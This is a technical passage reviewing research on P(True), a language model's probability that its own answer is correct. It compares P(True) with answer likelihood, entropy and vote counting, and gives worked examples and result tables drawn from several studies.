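More recent work on a related task also suggests that base models need little extra data to judge their answers well. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B could predict the scores another language model would give their open-ended answers. The models could largely do this before any targeted training, and training on 160 examples improved their calibration. But each condition had only one training run, and agreement with another language model is a weaker standard than correctness.

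The smallest models tested in 2022 got almost every answer wrong on arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval. Their good calibration and low Brier scores on these tasks mean little, because a model that is almost always wrong can score well by giving every answer a low probability of being correct. These low scores also hide part of the improvement with size, because a larger model that solves some of the problems has to work out which ones.

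Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. P(True) needs no such training. Unlike P(IK), it applies to a particular answer, so it can differ between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

### Stronger judges and harder answers

Model size could affect self-evaluation by changing both the answers a model writes and how it judges them. To separate these effects, Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size.

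Larger models were better at judging answers, as measured by AUROC, and answers from smaller models were easier for models of any size to judge. These two effects oppose each other when a model judges its own answers, because a larger model has more knowledge but also makes subtler mistakes. In the 2022 models the first effect was stronger, so the AUROC for a model's own answers rose with size.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in newer base models. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model score them and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the high-scoring answers. One of their scores was a normalised P(True) with the labels "Correct" and "Incorrect". In the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, the gain was larger when a stronger model scored the answers and smaller when a stronger model wrote them.

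The strength of the judge seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained models to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were correct and found no advantage for models judging their own answers. The stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, was the better predictor, which the paper attributes to its greater knowledge of the right answers. When the answers were hidden, Qwen and a Llama model were about equally good at predicting which questions each model would get right.

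The two effects of size work against each other, so self-evaluation does not necessarily keep improving as models grow. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested five recent models, from Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1, in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. The table gives their results for a single P(True) with those two models. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

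| | GPT-4.1: accuracy (%) | Ministral-3-3B: accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Ministral-3-3B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 36.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 55.8 | 34.9 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA | 42.2 | 20.2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 gave far more right answers, but its P(True) was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on only one of the three sets. These models come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so the comparison does not overturn the trend that Kadavath and colleagues saw within one family. It does show that we can't assume the more accurate of two models has the more informative P(True).

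### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers that received a P(True) above 0.5. Accuracy on those answers was substantially higher, and the difference grew with model size. They inferred that models improve faster at verifying answers than at generating them, in line with the common intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

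The growing difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can arise without any improvement in verification. Suppose that models of every size give a P(True) above 0.5 to 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. If a model's overall accuracy is a, its accuracy on the accepted answers is

0.8a / (0.8a + 0.4(1 − a)) = 2a / (1 + a).

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy on accepted answers | Difference |
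|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 points |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 points |
| 70% | 82.4% | 12.4 points |

The difference nearly quadruples as accuracy rises from 5% to 40%, even though the judge is the same. The smaller models of 2022 were near the bottom of this range on three of the five tasks, so some of the growth was to be expected. The rise in AUROC is better evidence and shows that verification improved, because AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers in this way. It is harder to say whether verification improved faster than generation, since AUROC and accuracy have no common scale.

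A model can also do well at self-evaluation by separating easy questions from hard ones, without distinguishing between answers to the same question. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly and a hard one incorrectly, and gives every answer to the easy question a P(True) of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.2. Its AUROC is perfect, and filtering out answers that score below 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. But the scores may reflect only the difficulty of each question. Sampling ten answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest P(True) would not improve accuracy.

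Two later papers tested this second use, choosing between answers to the same question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models pick the best of several answers they had written and compared the result with a random pick from the same answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, the models were not significantly better than the random pick. Having the models score each answer separately made little difference. The results for the Llama 2 models show some improvement with size (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

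| Llama 2 | TriviaQA: random | TriviaQA: chosen | GSM8k: random | GSM8k: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.1 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| 13B | 45.2 | 46.6 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 | 44.0 | 46.2 |

On TriviaQA, the 7B model did much worse than chance, while the 70B model gained 3.2 points, one of the two significant results. The direction matches what Kadavath and colleagues found, but the gains are small.

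Song and colleagues provide the closest test of the scaling claim, because they used only base models and a score equivalent to P(True). They measured the gain from filtering as a share of the largest gain possible. For example, raising accuracy on a question from 60% to 70% is a relative gain of 25%, since 40 points were available. This makes it easier to compare strong models with weak ones. The table shows the average relative gain, in percent, for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8k. For the first row, they kept the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct". For the second, the model wrote out its reasoning and a score from 1 to 10, and they kept answers that scored at least 8.

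| Qwen-1.5 | 0.5B | 1.8B | 4B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Correct" | −1.6 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 15.8 | −15.5 | −6.7 | 18.7 |
| Reasoning, then a score | −0.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 15.0 |

The gain rose fairly steadily with model size when verification used written reasoning, apart from a dip at 7B. When it used the token probability, as P(True) does, the gain rose up to 7B, became negative for the next two models and recovered at 72B. This supports the claim that larger models get relatively better at verification, but mainly for written reasoning rather than P(True).

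Song and colleagues ran the token-probability method on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and no model's accuracy rose by as much as one percentage point. Qwen-2 72B, for instance, was right 41.5% of the time and gained 0.3 points. Their explanation is that a model either has learned a fact or has not, and reading its own answer adds no information. This is compatible with the good results on TriviaQA in 2022, because the models there could have been distinguishing familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

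A model may recognise a fact before it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each, testing them after every pass through the data. All the models learned to tell the true answer from a false one before they could supply the answer themselves. With more training, generation usually caught up. The researchers supplied the false answers, and the models reasoned before giving their verdicts, so this is not a direct test of P(True). But it suggests that the lead of verification over generation depends on how well a model has learned the material.

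Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the facts. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify the facts but not state them. With the most coverage, they could do both.

Evidence beyond factual questions also suggested that larger models are better at verification. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), fine-tuned models wrote criticisms of their own summaries. People rated the criticisms from larger models as more helpful, even though those models' summaries were harder to criticise. The results on artificial tasks were less clear, and the paper reports no strong reason to consider the trend fundamental.

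## How does P(True) differ from the likelihood of the answer?

The answer likelihood and P(True) come from the same model, but they are probabilities of different events. For a question q and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ,

answer likelihood = p(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

P(True) = p("True" | q, a).

In the second formula, the answer is already given, so a model can assign a high probability to "True" for an answer it would rarely write.

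### Different wordings and several right answers

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it has only three possible replies. The last column shows the P(True) we would want from a model that is 80% sure of Canberra.

| Reply | Likelihood of the reply | Likelihood of its meaning | Ideal P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
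| "Sydney" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model's uncertainty about geography is the 0.8 to 0.2 split between the two cities. Splitting probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" lowers the likelihood of each reply, even though the two differ only in style.

The gap can be much larger when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model is asked for a prime number below 20 and names each of the eight primes with probability 0.12. Each of these answers has a low likelihood but is correct, so its P(True) should be close to 1. The wrong answer "Sydney" has a higher likelihood than any of the primes, so any likelihood cut-off low enough to include the primes would also include "Sydney".

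Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a related example, where a model must name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks whole numbers in this range uniformly at random gives each one a likelihood of 0.01 and is right about three times in four. The likelihood therefore can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but P(True) still could if the model can tell whether a given number is composite.

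Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a formula that covers all these cases. They imagine an ideal answerer that is unsure which replies are valid. It has a probability for each possible set of valid replies, and it only ever gives a reply that is valid according to the set it is working from. It follows that

likelihood of a reply = probability that the reply is valid × its average share,

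where the share is how often the answerer picks this reply, rather than another valid one, when the reply is valid. For "Canberra", the probability of being valid is 0.8 and the share is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which gives 0.5. For each prime, the probability of being valid is about 1 and the share is about 0.12.

An ideal answerer's likelihood for a reply is a share of its probability that the reply is valid, so the likelihood can't be higher than that probability. A high likelihood would therefore guarantee high confidence that the reply is valid, but a low one could come from doubt, unusual wording or a choice among many good answers. Real models sometimes break this rule by rejecting answers that they are very likely to give.

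If we add up the likelihoods of all wordings of an answer, the total equals P(True) in the ideal case where the question has exactly one correct answer and the model's verdicts reflect the same beliefs as its answers. If these totals are also calibrated, answers with a total of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Calibration alone would not make the two scores agree on each answer, because even a constant score can be perfectly calibrated.

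An answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so researchers usually estimate its total likelihood across all its wordings by sampling many answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. Some scores combine the agreement among samples with P(True).

### The effect of length

The likelihood is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.81, while one with twenty such tokens has a likelihood of 0.12. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which researchers often divide by the number of tokens:

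summed log-likelihood = Σ log p(aₜ | q, earlier tokens)

averaged log-likelihood = (1/n) × Σ log p(aₜ | q, earlier tokens).

This division is called length normalisation. Exponentiating the average log-probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers in this example.

Averaging can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Jefferson", at a probability of 0.5, and continues with nine tokens that each have a probability of 1. The likelihood is still 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0.93 because each of the nine predictable tokens counts as much as the name.

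Kadavath and colleagues used the average log-likelihood, not the sum, when they tested likelihood as a measure of what a model knows. They reasoned that a sum would partly measure length, since harder programming problems need longer solutions. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) uses answer length itself as a confidence score, on the theory that a model writes more when it doesn't know the answer. The summed log-likelihood includes this signal because it is the average multiplied by the length. Whether this helps depends on whether long answers to the questions at hand are more often wrong.

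P(True) needs no correction for answer length because the verdict is a single token however long the answer is, although this doesn't make long answers easier to judge.

### How well likelihood and entropy predict correctness

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested three likelihood-based measures. All three are meant to show whether a model can answer a question, not whether a particular answer is right, so the results are not a direct comparison with P(True).

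For the first measure, the model wrote one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers took the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. A low value means that the model assigned those tokens high probability on average. On TriviaQA, right answers had low values more often than wrong answers did. On HumanEval, the 52-billion-parameter model did poorly on all the problems where the value was high.

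The second measure was the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers:

H = average of −log p(a | q) over answers a sampled from the model.

Kadavath and colleagues estimated the entropy of a model's answers from 200 samples per question. They expected the model to repeat an answer it had learned, and otherwise to make up a different one each time. As expected, entropy on TriviaQA was lower on average for the questions that the 52B model got right.

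On HumanEval, the AUROC of the entropy fell as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, but they also wrote many different correct programs for the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer, especially for larger models.

The Canberra and prime examples show the same problem. With natural logarithms, the three replies about Australia have an entropy of 1.03, which falls to 0.50 if we pool the two wordings of Canberra. The replies about primes have an entropy of more than 2, even though that model makes hardly any mistakes. Pooling would not help there, because 7 and 11 are different answers.

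The third measure puts 30 sampled answers into one prompt and averages the negative log-probability over all their tokens. If the answers are alike, the later ones are easy to predict. This measure also had some success, but again got worse on HumanEval as models got larger.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested the likelihood much more broadly, using models from three recent open-weight families, six datasets and eight ways of choosing tokens. Within a dataset, answers with a higher likelihood tended to be correct more often. The relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, the relationship was negative for base models, so their likelier answers were more often wrong.

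These correlations make the likelihood look better at separating individual right answers from wrong ones than it is. Zenn and Geiping grouped the answers into ten bins by log-probability and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the scatter. The correlation can therefore be near 1 even when many wrong answers have high likelihoods.

The relationship was unreliable among different answers to the same question, where correlations were often weak and could be positive or negative. Settings that made the model produce likelier text did not reliably make it more accurate either. P(True) has a similar weakness, since the Llama 2 and Qwen models in the last section gained little from using their own verdicts to choose between answers to one question.

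### Both scores on the same questions

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod compared P(True) with the averaged and the summed likelihood on five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which has difficult multiple-choice questions that require reasoning and knowledge, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

The models did not write answers. The program computed the log-likelihood of the text of each option and chose the option with the highest average per token. It then turned the scores s of the options into probabilities:

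confidence in option i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₘ), summed over all options m.

The same model then judged the chosen option with a True/False prompt. Phalod tried a default version of this prompt and one whose opening sentence presents the task as an audit. Phalod also applied the same formula to the summed likelihood, but used that likelihood to choose the answers. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

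| Dataset and model | Accuracy (%) | Averaged likelihood | P(True), default prompt | P(True), audit prompt | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Phi-2 | 53.4 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.693 |
| ARC: Qwen-1.5B | 49.2 | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.693 |
| ARC: Qwen-7B | 60.2 | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.753 |
| ARC: TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9 | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8 | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.533 |
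| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 46.8 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-1.5B | 43.9 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen-7B | 52.9 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.5 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40.1 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.578 |

The accuracy is for answers chosen by averaged likelihood.

On ARC, P(True) was far better than the averaged likelihood for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. Qwen-7B gained the most, rising from 0.555 to 0.886, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.293 to 0.369. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen-7B had a clear gain. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, worse than guessing, because its wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than its right ones. The wording of the prompt made little difference on ARC, but on TruthfulQA, P(True) did better or worse than the averaged likelihood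 for Qwen-1.5B depending on the wording.

Size alone does not explain these results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen-7B, yet its P(True) was close to useless on both datasets. Its developers trained it to reason at length before answering, but here it had to give a verdict immediately.

The averaged likelihood is a weak baseline, so the jump to 0.886 makes P(True) look better than it is. On ARC, the averaged likelihood never rose above 0.557. One reason may be that the same score was used both to choose the answers and to detect mistakes, so every mistake is an option that scored higher than the correct one. Averaging also pushes the confidences together. If two options of ten tokens each have summed log-likelihoods of −10 and −15, the better one gets a confidence of 0.99 with sums but only 0.62 with averages.

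The summed likelihood did better against P(True), and it needs no second prompt. It beat P(True) on TruthfulQA for every model, with either prompt. On ARC, it had a lower AUROC than P(True) for Phi-2 and the Qwen models. But the two scores were tested on different sets of answers, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable.

The difference matters when a program uses the scores to decide which answers to keep. Phalod sorted the answers by confidence and measured the largest share a program could keep with at most 10% of the kept answers wrong. These are the results for Qwen-7B with the default prompt.

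| Score | ARC: share kept (%) | TruthfulQA: share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| P(True) | 46.3 | 0.3 |
| Summed likelihood | 33.4 | 11.8 |

At this strict standard, P(True) was the best choice on ARC and useless on TruthfulQA. At a looser standard, the summed likelihood did better than P(True) on ARC, probably because its answers were more accurate to begin with. When the program kept 80% of the answers, 23.5% of those selected by the summed likelihood were wrong, compared with 27.1% for P(True). Using P(True) to score the answers chosen by summed likelihood would have been a fairer test, and perhaps a better system.

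Phalod also tried the gap between the two most probable options and the entropy over all options, both computed from averaged likelihoods. Entropy performed close to chance on ARC. The gap did better than P(True) for Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.643, but both measures did much worse than P(True) for the Qwen models and Phi-2 on ARC.

P(True) was not necessarily well calibrated when it ranked answers well. For Qwen-7B on ARC, it had by far the best AUROC but also the highest ECE, 0.239, against 0.166 for the averaged likelihood and 0.155 for the summed likelihood. TinyLlama's P(True) on TruthfulQA had an ECE of 0.591. Phi-2 was the exception, as its P(True) had an ECE of 0.064 on ARC, lower than that of either likelihood.

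### A theorem about judging and generating

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice its rate of misjudgments on a related classification task. Because of how the theorem defines judging, this result does not show that models are better at checking answers than at producing them, so it does not support P(True).

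The simplest version has no prompts. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The generation error is the total probability that the model gives to texts in E. The judging task presents a valid text from the training distribution half of the time and a wrong text, drawn uniformly from E, the other half. A classifier labels a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. Then

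generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts the classifier accepts and the total probability that the training distribution assigns to them.

The proof is short. Twice the judging error equals the probability that a training text falls outside A plus the fraction of wrong texts that fall inside A.

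1. Each wrong text inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|. The fraction of wrong texts inside A is therefore no greater than the model's total probability for them.
2. The probability that a training text falls outside A is at most δ more than the model's own probability of producing a text outside A.
3. The texts outside A are either wrong or valid. The valid ones have a total model probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has at most 1/|E|.

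Adding these up shows that twice the judging error is at most the model's probability for all wrong texts, inside and outside A, plus |V|/|E| and δ. Rearranging gives the theorem.

The version with prompts replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. If the classifier misjudges 30% of cases and δ is close to 0, the model must give a wrong birthday at least 59% of the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

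The classifier in this theorem labels a text by comparing the model's likelihood for it with a threshold. The proof doesn't involve asking the model whether the text is valid or using the probability of "True", so the theorem doesn't show that P(True) is accurate, or more accurate than the likelihood.

The task also differs from judging one's own answers because the wrong texts are drawn at random from all possible errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to one wrong birthday and 0.1 to the right one. With a threshold of 1/364, the classifier accepts both dates and correctly rejects the other 363. Its judging error is about 0.1%, but it would accept every answer the model gives, and 90% of those are wrong. In P(True) experiments, the wrong answers to be judged are mostly errors the model tends to make. Davidson and colleagues point out that when a model checks its own output, the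 share of wrong candidates is one minus the model's accuracy.

The factor of 2 also gets smaller when there are few options. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound of

generation error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × the lowest judging error that any such threshold can achieve.

The factor is 1.5 for four options and 1 for two. With only two options, the theorem no longer makes generation harder than judging.

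### Models that reject their own answers

Before these formal results, researchers had noticed that models contradict themselves. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 is true or false.

If Li and colleagues had asked only for correct answers, a model that always answered "True" would have seemed perfectly consistent. They therefore asked for deliberately incorrect answers in some cases, and counted the model as consistent if its verdict matched the request. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own correct answer from two options in random order. Random verdicts would be consistent 50% of the time.

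| Model | Arithmetic (%) | Trivia questions (%) | Average over tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7 | 89.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 95.3 | 75.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9 | 79.9 | 59.9 |

These models are long out of date, and the test used written verdicts instead of probabilities, but it does show that a model's verdicts can't be inferred from its answers.

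Answering and checking are still distinct abilities in newer models. In *UQ* (2025), models answered very difficult questions and checked one another's answers. The gap between checking and answering tended to widen as models became more capable, though the trend was very noisy. OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though people often assume that the model that answers better also checks better.

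A model that gives a wrong answer and then judges it false is inconsistent, but its judgment is correct and useful. If a model judged all its answers true, P(True) would always be near 1 and could not separate right answers from wrong ones. P(True) can add information beyond the likelihood only if the two sometimes disagree and P(True) is often right when they do.

Training for consistency can still help, at least with weaker models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on pairs of answers and verdicts that agreed, without correctness labels. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and its verdicts became 6.3% more accurate. They suggest that an answer is more likely to be right when the model's verdict agrees with it.

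*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement using continuous scores. It correlated the log-odds of "Yes" with the log-odds of the answer's first token, over many candidate answers that the model had not necessarily written. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The main model was Gemma-2-2B.

| Task | All candidates | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
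| Naming a category, such as "insect" for a bee | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacing a word in context | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | – | 0.19 | – |
| Lambada | – | 0.06 | – |

The last two tasks included only correct answers. On those tasks, answers with a higher likelihood were hardly more likely to get a "Yes", as we would expect if the likelihood mostly reflects wording and how specific the question is.

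In one case, Gemma preferred "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". In another, its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The ideal answerer described earlier could produce the poodle result, because it could easily prefer "dog" to "mammal". It could not produce the olive result, because it never gives a high likelihood to an answer that it thinks is wrong.

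Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model to rank its verdicts in the same order as its likelihoods, but this did not always improve the verdicts. On the category task, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but the AUROC of the verdicts fell from 0.970 to 0.935. On TriviaQA, the share of right answers that the model accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%. On the word replacement task, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.861 to 0.870.

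### Does familiar text get a higher "True"?

The likelihood favors common phrases by construction. P(True) might favor them too, if a model tends to rate statements as true when they resemble text common in its training data. A wrong but familiar answer would then score high on both measures.

The *RankAlign* results are compatible with this. Among wrong answers, those with a higher likelihood tended to get a higher probability of "Yes", with correlations of 0.45 and 0.37. But likelier wrong answers may also be closer to the truth. On the category task, some wrong candidates were more similar to the right ones than others, and a model can reasonably be less sure that a nearly right answer is wrong than that an absurd one is. False beliefs would also produce such correlations, because they make a model both give a wrong answer and accept it.

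To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experimenter would have to change an answer's wording but keep its meaning. The 2026 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues has a suitable pair, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are equally correct names for the same condition. Any difference in P(True) between them would come from the wording.

That paper instead removes familiarity from the likelihood. It does this by subtracting either the log-probability of the answer's text without the question or the log-probability of the answer when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. Suppose "oganesson" has a probability of 0.001 when we ask for a noble gas and 0.00001 when we ask for something that is not a noble gas. The ratio is 100, which is strong evidence that the model classifies oganesson as a noble gas, even though it would rarely give that answer.

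The table shows how well each version separated right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC), and how strongly it correlated with the log-odds of "Yes". The models were Gemma-2-9b-it and, for HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b-it, both without extra training.

| Score | IFEval: AUROC | IFEval: correlation | HumanEval: AUROC | HumanEval: correlation | Categories: AUROC | Categories: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
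| Log-likelihood | 0.575 | 0.16 | 0.657 | 0.34 | 0.669 | 0.32 |
| Minus log-probability without the question | 0.810 | 0.44 | 0.729 | 0.22 | 0.777 | 0.50 |
| Minus log-probability as an incorrect answer | 0.645 | 0.25 | 0.711 | 0.39 | 0.812 | 0.48 |

Both corrections improved the AUROC on every task and raised the correlation with the verdicts in five of six cases. Much of the disagreement between likelihood and verdict therefore came from how common the text was, which affected the likelihood more than the verdict. P(True) may still be somewhat biased toward familiar text, but these results suggest that it is less biased than the likelihood.

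## Does it help to show the model several of its own answers?

In the basic form of P(True), the model sees a single proposed answer when it gives its verdict. Kadavath and colleagues also tried adding comparison samples, which are other answers by the same model to the same question. They sampled five answers at a temperature of 1, listed them as "brainstormed ideas" and then asked about one of the five. For the earlier question about Australia's capital, the prompt would look like this:

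```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: Canberra
It is Canberra
Sydney
Canberra
It is Canberra
Possible Answer: Sydney
Is the possible answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The possible answer is:
```

P(True) is again the probability of option (A).

Showing the model a list of its own answers improved performance significantly on the three tasks with short answers: TriviaQA, Lambada and arithmetic. It helped less on HumanEval and GSM8k, where the model writes a program or a worked solution. Long answers may be harder to compare, since two correct programs seldom look alike. Kadavath and colleagues charted the Brier score, the AUROC and the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5, but published no table of values, so readers can only estimate the size of the gains from the charts.

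The lowest Brier scores on every task came from runs that showed the model both a list of its own answers and twenty solved examples. Comparing the fixed six-example prompt with and without the list isolates the list's effect and shows the gain on short answers. Because the twenty examples mainly improved calibration, any better ranking of right answers above wrong ones came mostly from the list. The published comparison has no run with twenty examples and no list, so it doesn't show how much the list would add for a model that already had those examples.

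The gain in accuracy from keeping only answers that scored above 0.5 appeared both with and without the list.

### Frequencies or rivals?

The list could help for two reasons. It shows how often the model gives each answer, so the model can use an answer's likelihood when judging it. It also lets the model compare rival answers. A model that rates "Sydney" as plausible when shown it alone may reject it when "Canberra" is also listed.

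The 2022 experiment can't separate these reasons, because the list nearly always provides both kinds of help at once. Suppose the model answers Canberra 80% of the time, in one of two wordings, and Sydney 20% of the time. If the proposed answer is Sydney, Canberra appears 3.2 times on average among the other four samples, and at least once in 99.8% of cases. The model then sees both a rival answer and that Sydney is in the minority. It can also count the two wordings of Canberra as the same answer.

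The models may also have learned from the fixed prompt to count how often an answer appears. In the version with lists, the answer being judged appears three times out of five in the three solved examples with the verdict "True" and only once in the three with the verdict "False", so a model could get all six right by looking at frequency alone.

An experimenter could test the two reasons separately. Listing each distinct answer once would show the model the alternatives without their frequencies. Telling the model only that it gave this answer in one of five samples would provide the frequency without the alternatives. A list with false frequencies, such as four Sydneys and one Canberra, would show which kind of information influences the model more when the two conflict.

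No published study appears to have run this whole set of tests. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It sampled four answers per question, removed duplicates, and had the model judge an answer with or without the other candidates in the prompt. It tested Google's PaLM-2 Large and OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003). The table shows the AUROC of the probability of "Yes".

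| Model and task | Answer alone | With other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | 0.738 | 0.688 |
| PaLM-2, summaries of Reddit posts | 0.523 | 0.552 |
| GPT-3, TruthfulQA | 0.485 | 0.514 |

Showing the model rival answers without their frequencies made the ranking worse in the one case where it had been good. It improved the ranking slightly in the other two, where the scores were close to guessing. This suggests that rivals alone don't reliably help and that frequencies may explain much of the 2022 gain. But the evidence is weak, because Ren and colleagues did not test a list that kept the duplicates. Also, TruthfulQA answers are often full sentences, so some paraphrases may have remained after duplicates were removed.

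### Choosing from the list, with "none of the above"

Ren and colleagues also turned the candidates into a multiple-choice question. The model reads all the candidates, each labeled with a letter, and the program picks the one whose letter has the highest probability. With GPT-3, the chosen answer was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% when the model was asked about each answer separately and the program picked the one with the highest probability of "Yes".

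The letter's probability is a poor confidence score, however. If two candidates are both correct, they split the probability, so each may get only 0.5. If all the candidates are wrong, the most plausible one can still score highly.

Ren and colleagues therefore added "none of the above" as an extra option. A high probability for this option counts against the chosen answer. They also tested a hybrid, in which the model first chooses from the list and then judges the chosen answer alone. In the full version,

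confidence = P("Yes" for the chosen answer) − P("none of the above").

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the confidence is 0.5. The result can be negative, so it is useful for ranking answers but is not itself a probability of being correct. These are the AUROCs for PaLM-2:

| Score | TruthfulQA | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the chosen answer | 0.532 | 0.467 |
| "None of the above", reversed | 0.726 | 0.495 |
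| Hybrid, without "none of the above" | 0.738 | 0.522 |
| Hybrid, with "none of the above" | 0.753 | 0.521 |

Adding a "none of the above" option made a large difference on TruthfulQA, even though Kadavath and colleagues had found that their models chose it too rarely. Both findings can be true, because the option's probability can be too low on every question and still be higher on those where every candidate is wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared once the model judged the chosen answer separately. On TruthfulQA, the full hybrid was only 0.015 better than judging each answer alone, and on the summaries it was no better.

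### Counting votes instead

If the benefit comes from frequencies, a program could count the answers itself. In this method, known as self-consistency, the confidence in an answer is the share of samples that agree with it. In the list above, Canberra would get 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. The method works without token probabilities, but the program must be able to recognise that "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are the same answer.

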